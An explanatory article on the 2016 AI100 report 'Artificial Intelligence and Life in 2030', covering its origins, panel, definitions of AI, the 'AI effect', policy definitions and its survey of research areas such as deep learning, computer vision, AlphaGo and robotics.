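# How the 2016 AI100 Report Defined Artificial Intelligence, Surveyed Its Research and Told Its History

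## What was the 2016 AI100 report, and who wrote it?

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* is the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project known as AI100. Seventeen experts wrote it over about a year, and Stanford released it on 1 September 2016. Most of its 52 pages discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect daily life in a North American city by 2030. About nine pages cover AI as a field, with a definition, a survey of the eleven research areas attracting the most attention at the time, and a short history. AI100 commissions a report of this kind from a new panel roughly every five years and intends to continue for at least a century.

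### Origins

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, in 2008 and 2009. During his term he commissioned a one-year study of AI's long-term future, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The participants worked in three groups. Grosz listed the group leaders in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide talk for a 2015 conference: Milind Tambe for near-term disruptions, Dave McAllester for the long-term pace and control of AI, and Dave Waltz for ethics and law. All the participants met for three days in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

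In *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that set out the plan for AI100, Horvitz (2014) recalled that the participants were optimistic overall about what AI would bring. Grosz reported that they also disagreed about how much AI might disrupt society and whether people could lose control of it. But they saw clear value in repeating the exercise.

Horvitz argued in the memo that many of the questions were too large for a single study, whereas a programme running for a hundred years could build up an archive and let each group of experts start from the previous group's work. He thought a university would be the most stable host. He proposed the programme to colleagues at Stanford early in 2014, and the university accepted it in June. Stanford News reported in *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* that Eric and Mary Horvitz created the endowment. Horvitz (2016)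 gave its term as "as long as Stanford exists" in a later set of slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The project launched in December 2014.

The memo listed eighteen possible topics, from privacy and law to warfare, loss of control and the philosophy of mind. Under the first, technical trends, Horvitz asked how well people had predicted advances in AI in the past. The series is designed so that readers can return to that question. In the preface to the 2016 report, the series' organisers hoped that later readers would find the report useful "for both its failures and successes" as a prediction.

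A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees the project and decides what each report should be about. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel, which spends about a year writing the report and then disbands. The first Standing Committee, which first met in 2015, had seven members, including Horvitz and the chair, Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard.

### The charge

The committee expected to have several years to choose a subject and find a panel. Within a few months, however, AI was entering daily life and drawing public attention too fast for that schedule, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). The committee wrote its charge in the summer of 2015, recruited Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin to chair the panel, and had the panel at work by the middle of the autumn.

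The committee chose to focus the report on cities, because most people live in large urban areas and many AI technologies would affect the same people there. It had also considered a survey of AI's subfields and their condition, or a close study of one technology or one application, such as healthcare. It narrowed the focus to a typical North American city because the panel would not have time to cover the variety of cities around the world. In its charge, the committee asked the panel to identify advances that AI might make over fifteen years and their effects on daily life in such a city. It also asked what scientific, engineering, legal and policy work those advances would need, and how people could steer the results to benefit society.

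The choice of a city explains some of the report's uneven coverage. The survey of subfields could have been the whole document but takes up less than four pages. The report does not cover military uses, although warfare had been on Horvitz's list. The list also included loss of control, which the panel discussed in only a few sentences. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

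### The panel and how it worked

Thirteen of the seventeen members held university posts. The other four were Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X, Google's laboratory for long-range projects. Most members were computer scientists. Greg Hager and Julie Shah worked on robotics, Julia Hirschberg on speech and language, David Parkes and Kevin Leyton-Brown on the overlap of computing and economics, and Sarit Kraus and Milind Tambe (who had led a group in the AAAI study) on systems of many interacting agents. Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan, like Stone, studied how machines learn from rewards. The remaining members were William Press, who came from computational science; Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist; AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies; and Ryan Calo, a law professor.

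Only three panel members worked outside the United States: Kalyanakrishnan in India, Kraus in Israel and Leyton-Brown in Canada. Grosz and Stone conceded in 2018 that the hurry had left the panel "less geographically and field diverse than ideal", and that some readers had noticed. They added that the Standing Committee had since added more people from the social sciences and humanities. The panel's limited geography may not have done much harm to a forecast about North American cities. Its narrow range of fields matters more for the nine pages about AI itself, because the panel had no philosopher to question the definition or historian to check the history.

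The members first held a series of online sessions to settle which parts of city life to cover. They drafted sections of the report in one full day at the AAAI conference in February 2016 and revised them over the following months. In July they met in person for the last time, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), to choose the main messages printed in the report's margins. Grosz and Stone place this meeting at "the 2017 IJCAI conference", which must be a slip, since the report was out by September 2016. In its acknowledgments, the panel thanks Grosz for mediating "between two large, very passionate committees".

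In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article for the Computing Research Association, one panel member recalled that each of them had to describe progress from 2000 to 2030 in an area they already knew. The exercise turned up surprisingly few new and disruptive ideas. Instead, old ideas had combined in ways that surprised experts. Automated cars in 2016 were not very different from those of fifteen years earlier, yet several developments had together set off a burst of progress that nobody in the field had expected. The member admitted that such combinations are hard to predict. A panel that asks specialists to extend their own specialities will probably be better at predicting the continuation of existing trends than at predicting surprises, and it will also tend to find those specialities important. Several of the eleven areas in the survey, including crowdsourcing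 and algorithmic game theory, were ones in which panel members had built their reputations.

According to Grosz and Stone, the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment by people at the centre of the field. The report is therefore a negotiated middle position, and it seldom shows where panel members disagreed.

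### Where the three passages sit

The report has three levels of detail: an executive summary, a longer overview, and a core for readers who want the rest. The core begins with Section I, "What is Artificial Intelligence?" (pages 12 to 17), which defines AI and then surveys research in the field. Section II covers eight areas of city life, such as transport, healthcare and employment, and Section III covers public policy. The history is in Appendix I, the last three pages of the report.

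Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that Section I "lays the groundwork" for the two sections after it. The definition had to replace a picture of AI that the panel thought came mostly from films and novels. Stone likewise told Stanford News that, until then, most of what was known about AI had come from science fiction. The panel also needed the discussion of definitions for Section III, where it advised governments against regulating "AI" as though it were one thing.

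The panel meant the survey only to show which areas were receiving more attention than others in 2016, and warned that these were not necessarily more valuable. The overview includes a condensed version of the survey with a few lines on each area. The appendix gives background to the survey, and a footnote in Section I refers readers to it for the traditional core areas of AI research. The panel relied mainly on a single book for its history of AI, and said that a complete and balanced account was beyond its scope.

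The Standing Committee wanted the report to serve four audiences. It was meant to give the general public an accurate and readable picture of AI, help companies decide where to put their resources, help governments plan for AI, and help researchers and their funders set priorities and think about the ethical and legal questions that their work raises. The text reflects this mix of readers, with a definition that starts from a pocket calculator, which suits a newcomer, and a survey that ends with advice to young researchers about the older work they ought to know.

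In machine learning, a program improves at a task by using data instead of hand-written rules. To make a spam filter this way, an engineer collects messages that people have already sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and an algorithm finds the features that separate the two.

A neural network is one kind of model that can learn this way. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors, using a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how the error depends on each weight. When the network has many layers, the method is called deep learning.

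Symbolic AI dominated the field's early decades. Programmers write knowledge down as explicit symbols, and the program reasons over them by rules. A system for medical diagnosis, for example, might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". Deep learning had just sidelined this approach when the panel wrote the report, and both the survey and the appendix describe the field from that perspective.

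### What became of the text

Newspapers and broadcasters covered the report widely in September 2016. Grosz and Stone also mentioned requests to translate it, its use in AI courses, and an invitation for Stone to speak in February 2017, when Finland's prime minister announced a national AI strategy. In the United States, they wrote, it helped shape workshops sponsored by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the resulting reports. How much it shaped them is hard to tell, because Grosz and Stone were describing their own project's influence and the White House published its report on the future of AI on 12 October 2016, only six weeks after the panel's. The panel member who wrote for the Computing Research Association was more cautious and called the whole AI100 series "an uncontrolled experiment", because nobody can know what researchers would have done without it.

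*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) provides firmer evidence that the report was used. It refers readers to the AI100 study for the state of the art in AI and presents its own plan as an extension of that study. At least one group of research planners was therefore using the survey as intended three years after it was published. By then AI100 had also started the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, which first appeared in December 2017.

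The second AI100 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), was partly a response to complaints about the first. In 2019 the Standing Committee, now chaired by Stone and expanded to thirteen members, funded two preparatory workshops meant to bring in historians, philosophers, anthropologists and others missing from the first panel. Michael Littman of Brown University led the new panel, which again had seventeen members. Only Julie Shah had also served on the 2016 panel. The committee asked the new panel to review the first report and note what had changed, and gave it a set of questions that every later panel would also answer.

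The 2021 panel did this by annotating the online version of the 2016 text with links and with notes that appear when a reader hovers over a passage. Littman, Ajunwa, Berger and colleagues (2021) summarised the main comparisons in *Annotations on the 2016 Report*. The first panel had set military matters aside, but by 2021 governments were treating AI as a question of national security. The first panel had also tended to balance each possible harm against a better future that careful deployment could bring, whereas the 2021 panel considered many of those harms no longer hypothetical. It cited the two reports' use of words such as "bias", "privacy" and "safety" as a sign of the shift. These comparisons concern the social and political side of the 2016 report, and the summary does not assess the report's definition of AI, list of research areas or history.

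A third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge chaired its panel, according to *Presenting the 2025 AI Index*, an events page of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel answered twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with earlier panels' assessments.

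## How did the panel define artificial intelligence?

The panel gave two definitions of AI. It borrowed the first from Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist, who defined AI by its aim of making machines intelligent. The second was that AI is what AI researchers do. The panel also argued that intelligence comes in degrees and that people's idea of what counts as AI changes over time. It never said how intelligent a machine must be to count as AI, and most objections to its account stem from that omission.

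### A field without an agreed definition

The panel opened AI100's *Defining AI* by saying that the lack of a precise, universally accepted definition "probably has helped the field to grow, blossom, and advance". It said researchers had instead worked from "a rough sense of direction". The panel gave no evidence or examples of this benefit, but the claim is plausible. If the founders had defined AI as reasoning with symbols, for instance, the definition might have excluded the neural networks that later produced much of the progress.

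*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) credits nearly the same sentence to a 1997 essay by Philip Agre. The panel named no source for the sentence, and the paper does not list the AI100 report among its references, so it is unclear who wrote it first.

They also describe a 2003 analysis that casts some doubt on the idea that the field prospered because it lacked a written definition. Latanya Sweeney took 996 works cited in the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and sorted them by the textbook's four types of definition: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. All but nine fell under the two rational types. Sweeney thought that the conflicting meanings of "AI" put the field at risk, but these numbers suggest that researchers largely agreed on their aim, at least those whom Russell and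 Norvig cited. The field may have prospered because it had a tacit definition.

### Nilsson's definition and the spectrum of intelligence

The panel still considered a definition important, and took one from Nilsson's 2010 book on the history of AI. Nilsson defines AI as the "activity devoted to making machines intelligent", and intelligence as the quality that "enables an entity to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". AI is therefore something people do. The word "entity" lets the definition of intelligence cover animals and people as well as machines, and Nilsson does not make human beings the standard. The definition fits under rational action in Russell and Norvig's scheme, because it concerns how well an entity acts and leaves open how it thinks.

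The panel then asked whether a pocket calculator, which does sums much faster than a person and almost never makes a mistake, is intelligent. It answered that intelligence lies on a spectrum with several dimensions, and that a calculator and a human brain differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", not in kind. The panel thought the same four factors could place speech recognition software, animal brains, cruise control, Go-playing programs and thermostats on the spectrum.

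The report did not define these factors or place systems along them. The table below roughly places four systems, taking scale to mean the amount of information a system handles or has learned from.

| System | Scale | Speed | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature reading, one switch | Reacts as the room warms or cools | Runs unattended for months, towards a temperature that a person sets | Heating only |
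| Calculator | A few numbers at a time | Far faster than a person | Waits for every key press | Arithmetic only |
| Go program | A network trained on a vast number of positions | Examines many positions before each move | Chooses all its own moves, in a game that a person starts | One game |
| General-purpose model of 2026 | A network trained on a large share of the text on the internet | Writes a page in seconds, but adds more slowly than a calculator | Can work through a long task from a single instruction | Prose, program code, mathematics, images and much else |

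The thermostat is more autonomous than the calculator but slower, so which one is more intelligent overall depends on how much each factor counts. The scheme is a partial order, meaning that one system ranks above another only if it is at least as high on all four factors and higher on at least one. The 2026 model leads on three of the four, but it does not outrank a calculator because the calculator is faster at arithmetic.

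The panel also gave no way to combine the four factors and no cut-off point, so its scheme can't determine which of these systems are AI. Other authors do set a threshold. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, whose textbook definition appears in the European Commission report *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020), count thermostats as "agents", along with worms, dogs and companies, because all of them act in an environment. But they say an agent acts intelligently only if it also adapts to changing circumstances and goals and learns from experience, and an ordinary thermostat does neither. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Pei Wang similarly defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A calculator already has all the rules it needs and never changes, so by his definition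 it has no intelligence.

The panel could have used Nilsson's own wording to draw such a line. A thermostat functions appropriately, but it responds only to the present temperature, so a strict reader could conclude that it lacks foresight and is therefore not intelligent. The panel's four factors do not measure foresight, and the panel did not explain how it got from Nilsson's two tests to these factors.

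Generality has become the most disputed of the factors. Several companies now say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. The term usually means a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* notes that it was once used mainly in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. The panel's spectrum would not settle the dispute, because it treats systems as more or less general without setting a point at which a system becomes general.

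### The moving frontier and the AI effect

A calculator is on the spectrum of intelligence, but nobody calls it AI because, according to the panel, the frontier of AI has moved far beyond it. By 2016, a calculator was only one of the millions of functions a smartphone could perform, and developers were working to improve and generalise those functions. Whether a device counts as AI therefore depends partly on the date. The panel described the field as "a continual endeavor to push forward the frontier of machine intelligence".

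This led the panel to describe the "AI effect", or "odd paradox", citing Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. AI researchers produce a new technology, people get used to it and stop calling it AI, and a newer technology takes over the name. What people call AI often changes along with the frontier of what developers are trying to build, but developers can go on improving a product long after the public has stopped thinking of it as AI.

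Researchers had complained about the effect for decades. Krafft and colleagues quote John McCarthy, one of the field's founders: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who reviewed the AI100 report on a blog in 2016, recalled that critics soon dismissed Deep Blue as a collection of brute-force methods without real intelligence.

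A 2019 survey by Krafft and colleagues gives some idea of how strong the AI effect is. They showed 98 AI researchers pictures and descriptions of six technologies and asked whether each was based on AI, without defining the term. Of these researchers, 93% agreed at least somewhat that Apple's voice assistant Siri was AI. The figure was 80% for automated licence plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photographs, and 60% for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Only 11% said the same of an infrared camera, and nobody did of binoculars. Licence plate reading was not cutting-edge technology in 2019, yet most researchers still called it AI, while city employees in earlier research had not. The AI effect may be weaker among specialists than among other people, though it is also possible that the city employees had never thought of these tools as AI.

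The panel predicted that the AI effect, in which familiar products lose the AI label, would continue. So far generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, has kept the label. Hundreds of millions of people have grown used to chatbots and still call them AI, and the third AI100 report has "AI Goes Mainstream" in its title. One reason may be that companies now benefit from keeping the label. Jerry Leichter, who commented on Wladawsky-Berger's post, observed that marketers apply it to anything it might help to sell.

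### AI as what AI researchers do

*An Operational Definition (Annotated)*, by Stone, Brooks and Brynjolfsson, gives the second definition in a later passage, saying that AI "can also be defined by what AI researchers do". This definition does not mention the frontier. The panel described AI as primarily a branch of computer science "that studies the properties of intelligence by synthesizing intelligence". It cited "Artificial Intelligence: An Empirical Science", a 1995 article by Herbert Simon, another founder of the field. On this view, an AI researcher studies planning by writing a program that plans and seeing where it succeeds and fails, whereas a psychologist observes how people plan.

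The panel noted that AI had borrowed from other fields that study intelligence, including psychology, economics, neuroscience and linguistics. It gave the example of artificial neural networks, which began with ideas about how information flows through biological neurons. The panel said it concentrated on software because that was the trend in the field, but added that new chips designed for neural networks were tying software and hardware more closely together. Hardware turned out to matter more than the panel suggested. According to Smith, the 2026 panel attributes the chief advances in generative AI to scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and computing power.

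Nilsson's definition gives researchers a constant purpose, the frontier explains why their work keeps changing, and the operational definition identifies them as the people who change it. Under the operational definition, translation was an AI problem in the 1950s because researchers were trying to make machines do it, and it remains one as long as they keep working on it, even if travellers no longer think of their phone's translator as AI. The operational definition is therefore less vulnerable to the AI effect than public usage is.

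However, the two definitions differ on the purpose of the work. Nilsson described something close to engineering, in which the goal is to build an intelligent machine, while Simon described a science that uses machines to understand intelligence. A company that builds a chatbot to sell is clearly doing AI in Nilsson's sense, but may not be in Simon's.

### Circularity and the observer's judgment

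Wladawsky-Berger called the operational definition circular, because a reader must know who the AI researchers are before knowing what AI is. Leichter answered in the comments that the definition of any academic field is circular in the same way. Mathematics is what mathematicians study, and mathematicians are the people other mathematicians recognise as doing mathematics. There are always doubtful cases, such as logicians and string theorists, but nobody concludes from them that mathematics is undefined.

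One practical way to avoid the circularity is to rely on institutions such as conferences. Krafft and colleagues counted people as AI researchers if they described themselves that way or had published at one of five named conferences. For the Commission's AI Watch service, which monitors AI in Europe, Samoili and colleagues studied 55 documents from 1955 to 2019 that defined or described AI. They also looked at the topics of leading AI conferences and used language-processing software to extract keywords from a large body of AI literature. From these sources they built a list of subfields, including automated reasoning, machine learning and computer vision. They call the result an operational definition, and it comes very close to putting the panel's idea into practice.

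Neither reply addresses another problem, which is that if AI is what its researchers do, they cannot be wrong about its boundaries, and their funders help to set those boundaries. Leichter noticed the influence of funders in 2016. It has probably grown since, given that the 2026 panel, in Smith's summary, finds frontier development concentrated among a small number of American and Chinese actors.

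Nilsson's definition has a different problem, because whether something functions "appropriately" and "with foresight" is a matter of opinion. A thermostat that keeps heating a house with the windows open does what its owner asked but wastes the owner's money, so observers can disagree about whether it functions appropriately. The panel accepted this, writing that how one characterises AI depends on "the credit one is willing to give" to software and hardware.

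One remedy is to judge a system against a stated goal. Poole and Mackworth ask whether an agent's actions suit its circumstances and its goals, counting both short-term and long-term consequences. This is close to Nilsson's definition with the missing parts filled in, but someone still has to say what a machine's goals are. Samoili and colleagues doubt that any wording can remove the difficulty. They argue that intelligence is subjective and abstract, so an objective definition gives a false impression of precision. The survey of the six technologies is a better defence of the panel, since it found that researchers agree on most cases without any definition. They split over the Roomba, which moves about a room on its own but does only one job, and a spectrum without a threshold helps least with that sort of machine.

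### Definitions for law and policy

Legislators need more than rough agreement on what AI is, because companies have to know in advance whether a law applies to them. In the policy part of its report, the panel advised against regulating AI in general, because AI has no clear definition and is not any one thing, and because the risks differ greatly between fields of use.

Krafft and colleagues compared researchers' definitions of AI with those in 40 policy and ethics documents published between 2017 and 2019. Of the 18 researchers in their first survey who wrote their own definition, 72% emphasised ideal or rational performance, as Nilsson did. The sample was small, and the two people classifying the answers initially agreed on only 56% of them. In a more convincing second survey, 86 researchers were shown one example of each of Russell and Norvig's four types of definition, and 65% preferred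 a rational one. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in the policy documents compared machines with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

They argue that the difference matters because a definition based on human likeness directs attention to machines that do not yet exist. An official who thinks of AI as a humanlike machine may overlook a licence plate reader that the police already use. The argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, when widely used systems hold conversations and write programs, but a humanlike definition would still exclude the licence plate reader.

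Krafft and colleagues recommended the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019. It covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", with varying levels of autonomy. It replaces Nilsson's "appropriately" with somebody's stated objectives, and it includes technology already in use, whether or not the public still regards it as AI. However, it sets a threshold almost as low as the panel's spectrum does. Read literally, it covers a thermostat, which decides when to switch on the heating to reach a temperature that a person has set.

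The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which follows a revised version of the OECD text, has a narrower definition. An AI system under the Act must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. This excludes simple thermostats and calculators. The test concerns how a system works, so a system remains covered even after people get used to it.

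AI Watch shows that a definition can also be useful even if it changes over time. Samoili and colleagues started from the wording of the Commission's expert group, which describes systems that perceive their environment through data, interpret it and choose the best action towards a complex goal. They considered this comprehensive but too technical for some purposes, such as surveys of businesses. They designed their own list of subfields and keywords to find companies and research groups that work on AI, and to be updated regularly. That is reasonable for collecting statistics, but a list that keeps changing would be a poor basis for fining companies.

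The panel was therefore half right about regulation. The lack of an agreed definition was a weaker obstacle than it believed, because legislators have written a general definition of AI that excludes at least the simplest machines. The panel's second reason has held up better, since the AI Act uses a single definition of AI but attaches many of its strictest duties to particular uses, such as recruitment and medical devices.

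### Did ChatGPT arrive as a "bolt from the blue"?

The panel ended its discussion of the AI effect by writing that AI technologies get better "in a continual, incremental way" and that AI does not deliver "a life-changing product as a bolt from the blue".

Six years later, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was a modest technical step. OpenAI had further trained a language model from an existing series to hold conversations, and developers had been able to use an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. The years of scaling before and after the release also fit the panel's description of continual improvement.

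The public experienced ChatGPT quite differently. It gained a million users in five days. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice for a talk by 2026 panel chair Michael Wooldridge, generative AI went from a research preview to daily use by a substantial share of the world's population within five years. In a statement quoted in Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), Wooldridge said that powerful general-purpose tools had been "a point of speculation" as recently as 2021. ChatGPT was a small technical step, but it showed years of accumulated progress to people who had not been following it. The panel's sentence was about products, and on that reading ChatGPT is a clear counterexample.

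Experts were also surprised, which is harder to reconcile with the panel's reassuring tone. Wooldridge was due to ask in his talk why people in the field had underestimated how far they could get by scaling the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Even incremental progress can be hard to predict, because nobody knows in advance which abilities the next increase in scale will bring. The 2016 panel already had some warning of this from the sudden progress of automated cars. The 2026 panel is much less sure of itself. It writes that few people predicted the present state of AI even five years ago and, as Smith reports, expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the current pace continues.

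## Which research areas did the panel pick out, and how has its survey held up?

The panel named eleven research areas that were attracting unusual attention in 2016, listing machine learning first. Most of the trends it described continued. The panel's largest error was believing that each application of AI needed years of its own research. By 2026, general-purpose models were writing software, proving theorems and designing proteins.

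### Why the panel thought AI was booming

AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)* says that AI's appeal until about 2000 lay mostly in its promise, and that much of that promise was fulfilled over the next fifteen years. The panel mainly credited the maturing of machine learning. Cloud computing supplied processing power, the web supplied data, and deep learning made good use of both. Sensing hardware also improved, and new markets for data-driven products gave companies a reason to fund research.

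The panel also wrote that the field was moving towards "human-aware and trustworthy" systems. Its list of eleven research areas only partly supports this. Collaborative systems and crowdsourcing both involve people, but none of the areas is about making a system fair, secure or understandable. The panel called for such research in its policy recommendations, so it may have been describing a hope as much as a trend. In AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, the 2021 panel still counted cooperating smoothly with people and respecting their values in decisions as an unsolved problem.

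The panel's eleven areas were large-scale machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning, robotics, computer vision, natural language processing, collaborative systems, crowdsourcing and human computation, algorithmic game theory and computational social choice, the Internet of Things, and neuromorphic computing. They overlap a good deal. For example, deep learning is a method that helps to solve problems such as computer vision. The panel called the areas "hot" without naming its metric, so nobody can check the selection. It also expected some neglected areas to become popular again.

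### Deep learning

The panel's entry on deep learning is only two sentences long. It credits the method with large gains in computer vision and "significant inroads" into audio, speech and language. In the terms of the panel's footnote, backpropagation finds the gradient of the loss, meaning the derivative of the network's error with respect to each weight. Gradient descent then uses it to update the weights:

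$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the loss and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and predicts *y = wx*. The input is 2, the correct answer is 6, and the weight starts at 1, so the network predicts 2. The squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16, and its derivative with respect to the weight is 2(*wx* − 6)*x* = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it close to 3, the weight that gives the correct answer.

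In a network with many layers, an early weight affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation therefore starts at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule to multiply derivatives. If *h = w₁x* and *y = w₂h*, the derivative of the loss with respect to *w₁* is its derivative with respect to *y* times *w₂* times *x*. The algorithm reuses the results from later layers, so one backward pass gives the derivative for every weight, even when there are billions of them.

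In AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, the 2021 panel named machine learning, especially deep learning, as the core technology behind most of the visible advances since 2016. It gave special credit to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. Although researchers had introduced these networks in 2014, the 2016 survey discusses recognising and captioning images but not creating them.

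### Computer vision

The panel wrote that until a few years before the report, most programs for classifying images used support vector machines. Engineers first designed measurements by hand, such as the directions of the edges in each patch of an image. The support vector machine then learned which boundary between two categories left the widest gap on either side, but it could not improve the measurements.

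A convolutional neural network learns both. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Because each filter is the same everywhere, it can detect an edge in any position. Later layers combine edges into textures, parts and whole objects.

The results of the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples, show the change. The table gives the winners' error rates. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses.

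| Year | Error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Support vector machines |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Support vector machines |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Convolutional network with 8 layers |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Convolutional networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Convolutional network with 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Convolutional networks with up to 152 layers |

The usual figure for human error on this test, 5.1%, comes from one researcher who labelled 1,500 images after practising. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. The panel was careful to write that computers beat people at some "narrowly defined" classification tasks, but the report's overview leaves out that qualifier.

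Vision continued to improve, and the 2021 panel reported that training on ImageNet had become 100 times faster in three years. It also described resulting uses, including face recognition and deepfakes. Vision has since become one ability of general-purpose models. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), several leading models match or exceed human baselines on multimodal reasoning, which involves questions that combine text with images or other media.

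### Reinforcement learning and AlphaGo

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to choose well-rewarded actions more often. The panel wrote that the idea was decades old but had had little practical success until deep learning gave it a "shot in the arm". The panel's example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016.

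Go is hard for computers because there are so many possible moves and because it is difficult to judge who is ahead. The best approach before AlphaGo was Monte Carlo tree search, described in IEEE Spectrum (2014). Instead of judging who is ahead, the program plays out random sequences of moves and favours the moves that lead to more wins, so it needs to know only the rules. AlphaGo added two deep networks to this search. The policy network gives a probability for each possible move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position (INFORMS, 2016).

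*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) describes how Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained the networks. They first trained the policy network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It was right 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier program. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, they had the improved copy play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the winner from these positions.

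During a match, AlphaGo explored possible continuations thousands of times before each move. At every position in the tree it followed the move with the highest value of

$$Q + u, \qquad u \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

where *Q* is the average result of that move so far, *P* is its probability according to the policy network, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus *u* steers the search towards promising moves and shrinks as the program explores them. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game.

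The panel gave two accounts of why AlphaGo won. The survey credited the victory "in large part" to reinforcement learning. *Appendix I* used AlphaGo as an example of how intelligent systems need many ideas, including several learning algorithms and a sophisticated search. The appendix is closer to what Silver and colleagues found. Their search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the copy improved by self-play, probably because people consider a wider range of good moves. Reinforcement learning helped mainly through the value network. The version that combined this network with playouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

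AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without any human games, further supports the survey's account. Math Scholar's *AI's tortuous history* reports that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none. It still needed search. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, but rated its network without search at 3,055, well below the version that had beaten Lee.

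The panel expected reinforcement learning to help AI act in the physical world. It has done so to some extent, but it has had a larger effect on language models. Developers now reward a model for reaching answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. The model learns to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. According to Smith's summary, the 2026 panel sees the frontier shifting towards this kind of reasoning and towards using more computing power when a model answers. AlphaGo's search was an early example of using computing power this way, since extra computation before each move improved its play.

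### Robotics

The panel wrote that robotic navigation, "at least in static environments, is largely solved". In a static environment nothing moves except the robot, which can build a map, keep track of its place on it and plan a route. The claim was reasonable, but city streets and family homes are not static. By 2021 the optimistic forecasts for self-driving cars had failed, and the new panel partly blamed how hard and expensive it was to make cars safe enough in complex surroundings. Driverless cars were running in a few favourable places, such as Phoenix, Arizona, and have since spread to several American and Chinese cities.

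The 2016 panel thought deep learning had barely begun to affect robotics, largely because robots lacked the big labelled data sets that had helped other areas. A person can label a photograph in seconds, but a robot has to physically try to pick up a cup before anyone can record the result. Reinforcement learning needs no labels, but the panel pointed out that it requires a robot to explore without harming itself or others.

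This diagnosis has held up well. By 2021, robot arms with deep-learning vision could pick up randomly placed, overlapping objects at useful speeds, but most types of robot were still confined to laboratories. Even Atlas, a humanoid robot that could do backflips, relied on classical control theory and painstaking engineering as well as learning. Researchers have since pooled recordings of people operating robots by remote control and built robot software on models already trained on web images and text. Both methods ease the shortage of training data, but the web contains little information about touch and force.

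### The other seven areas

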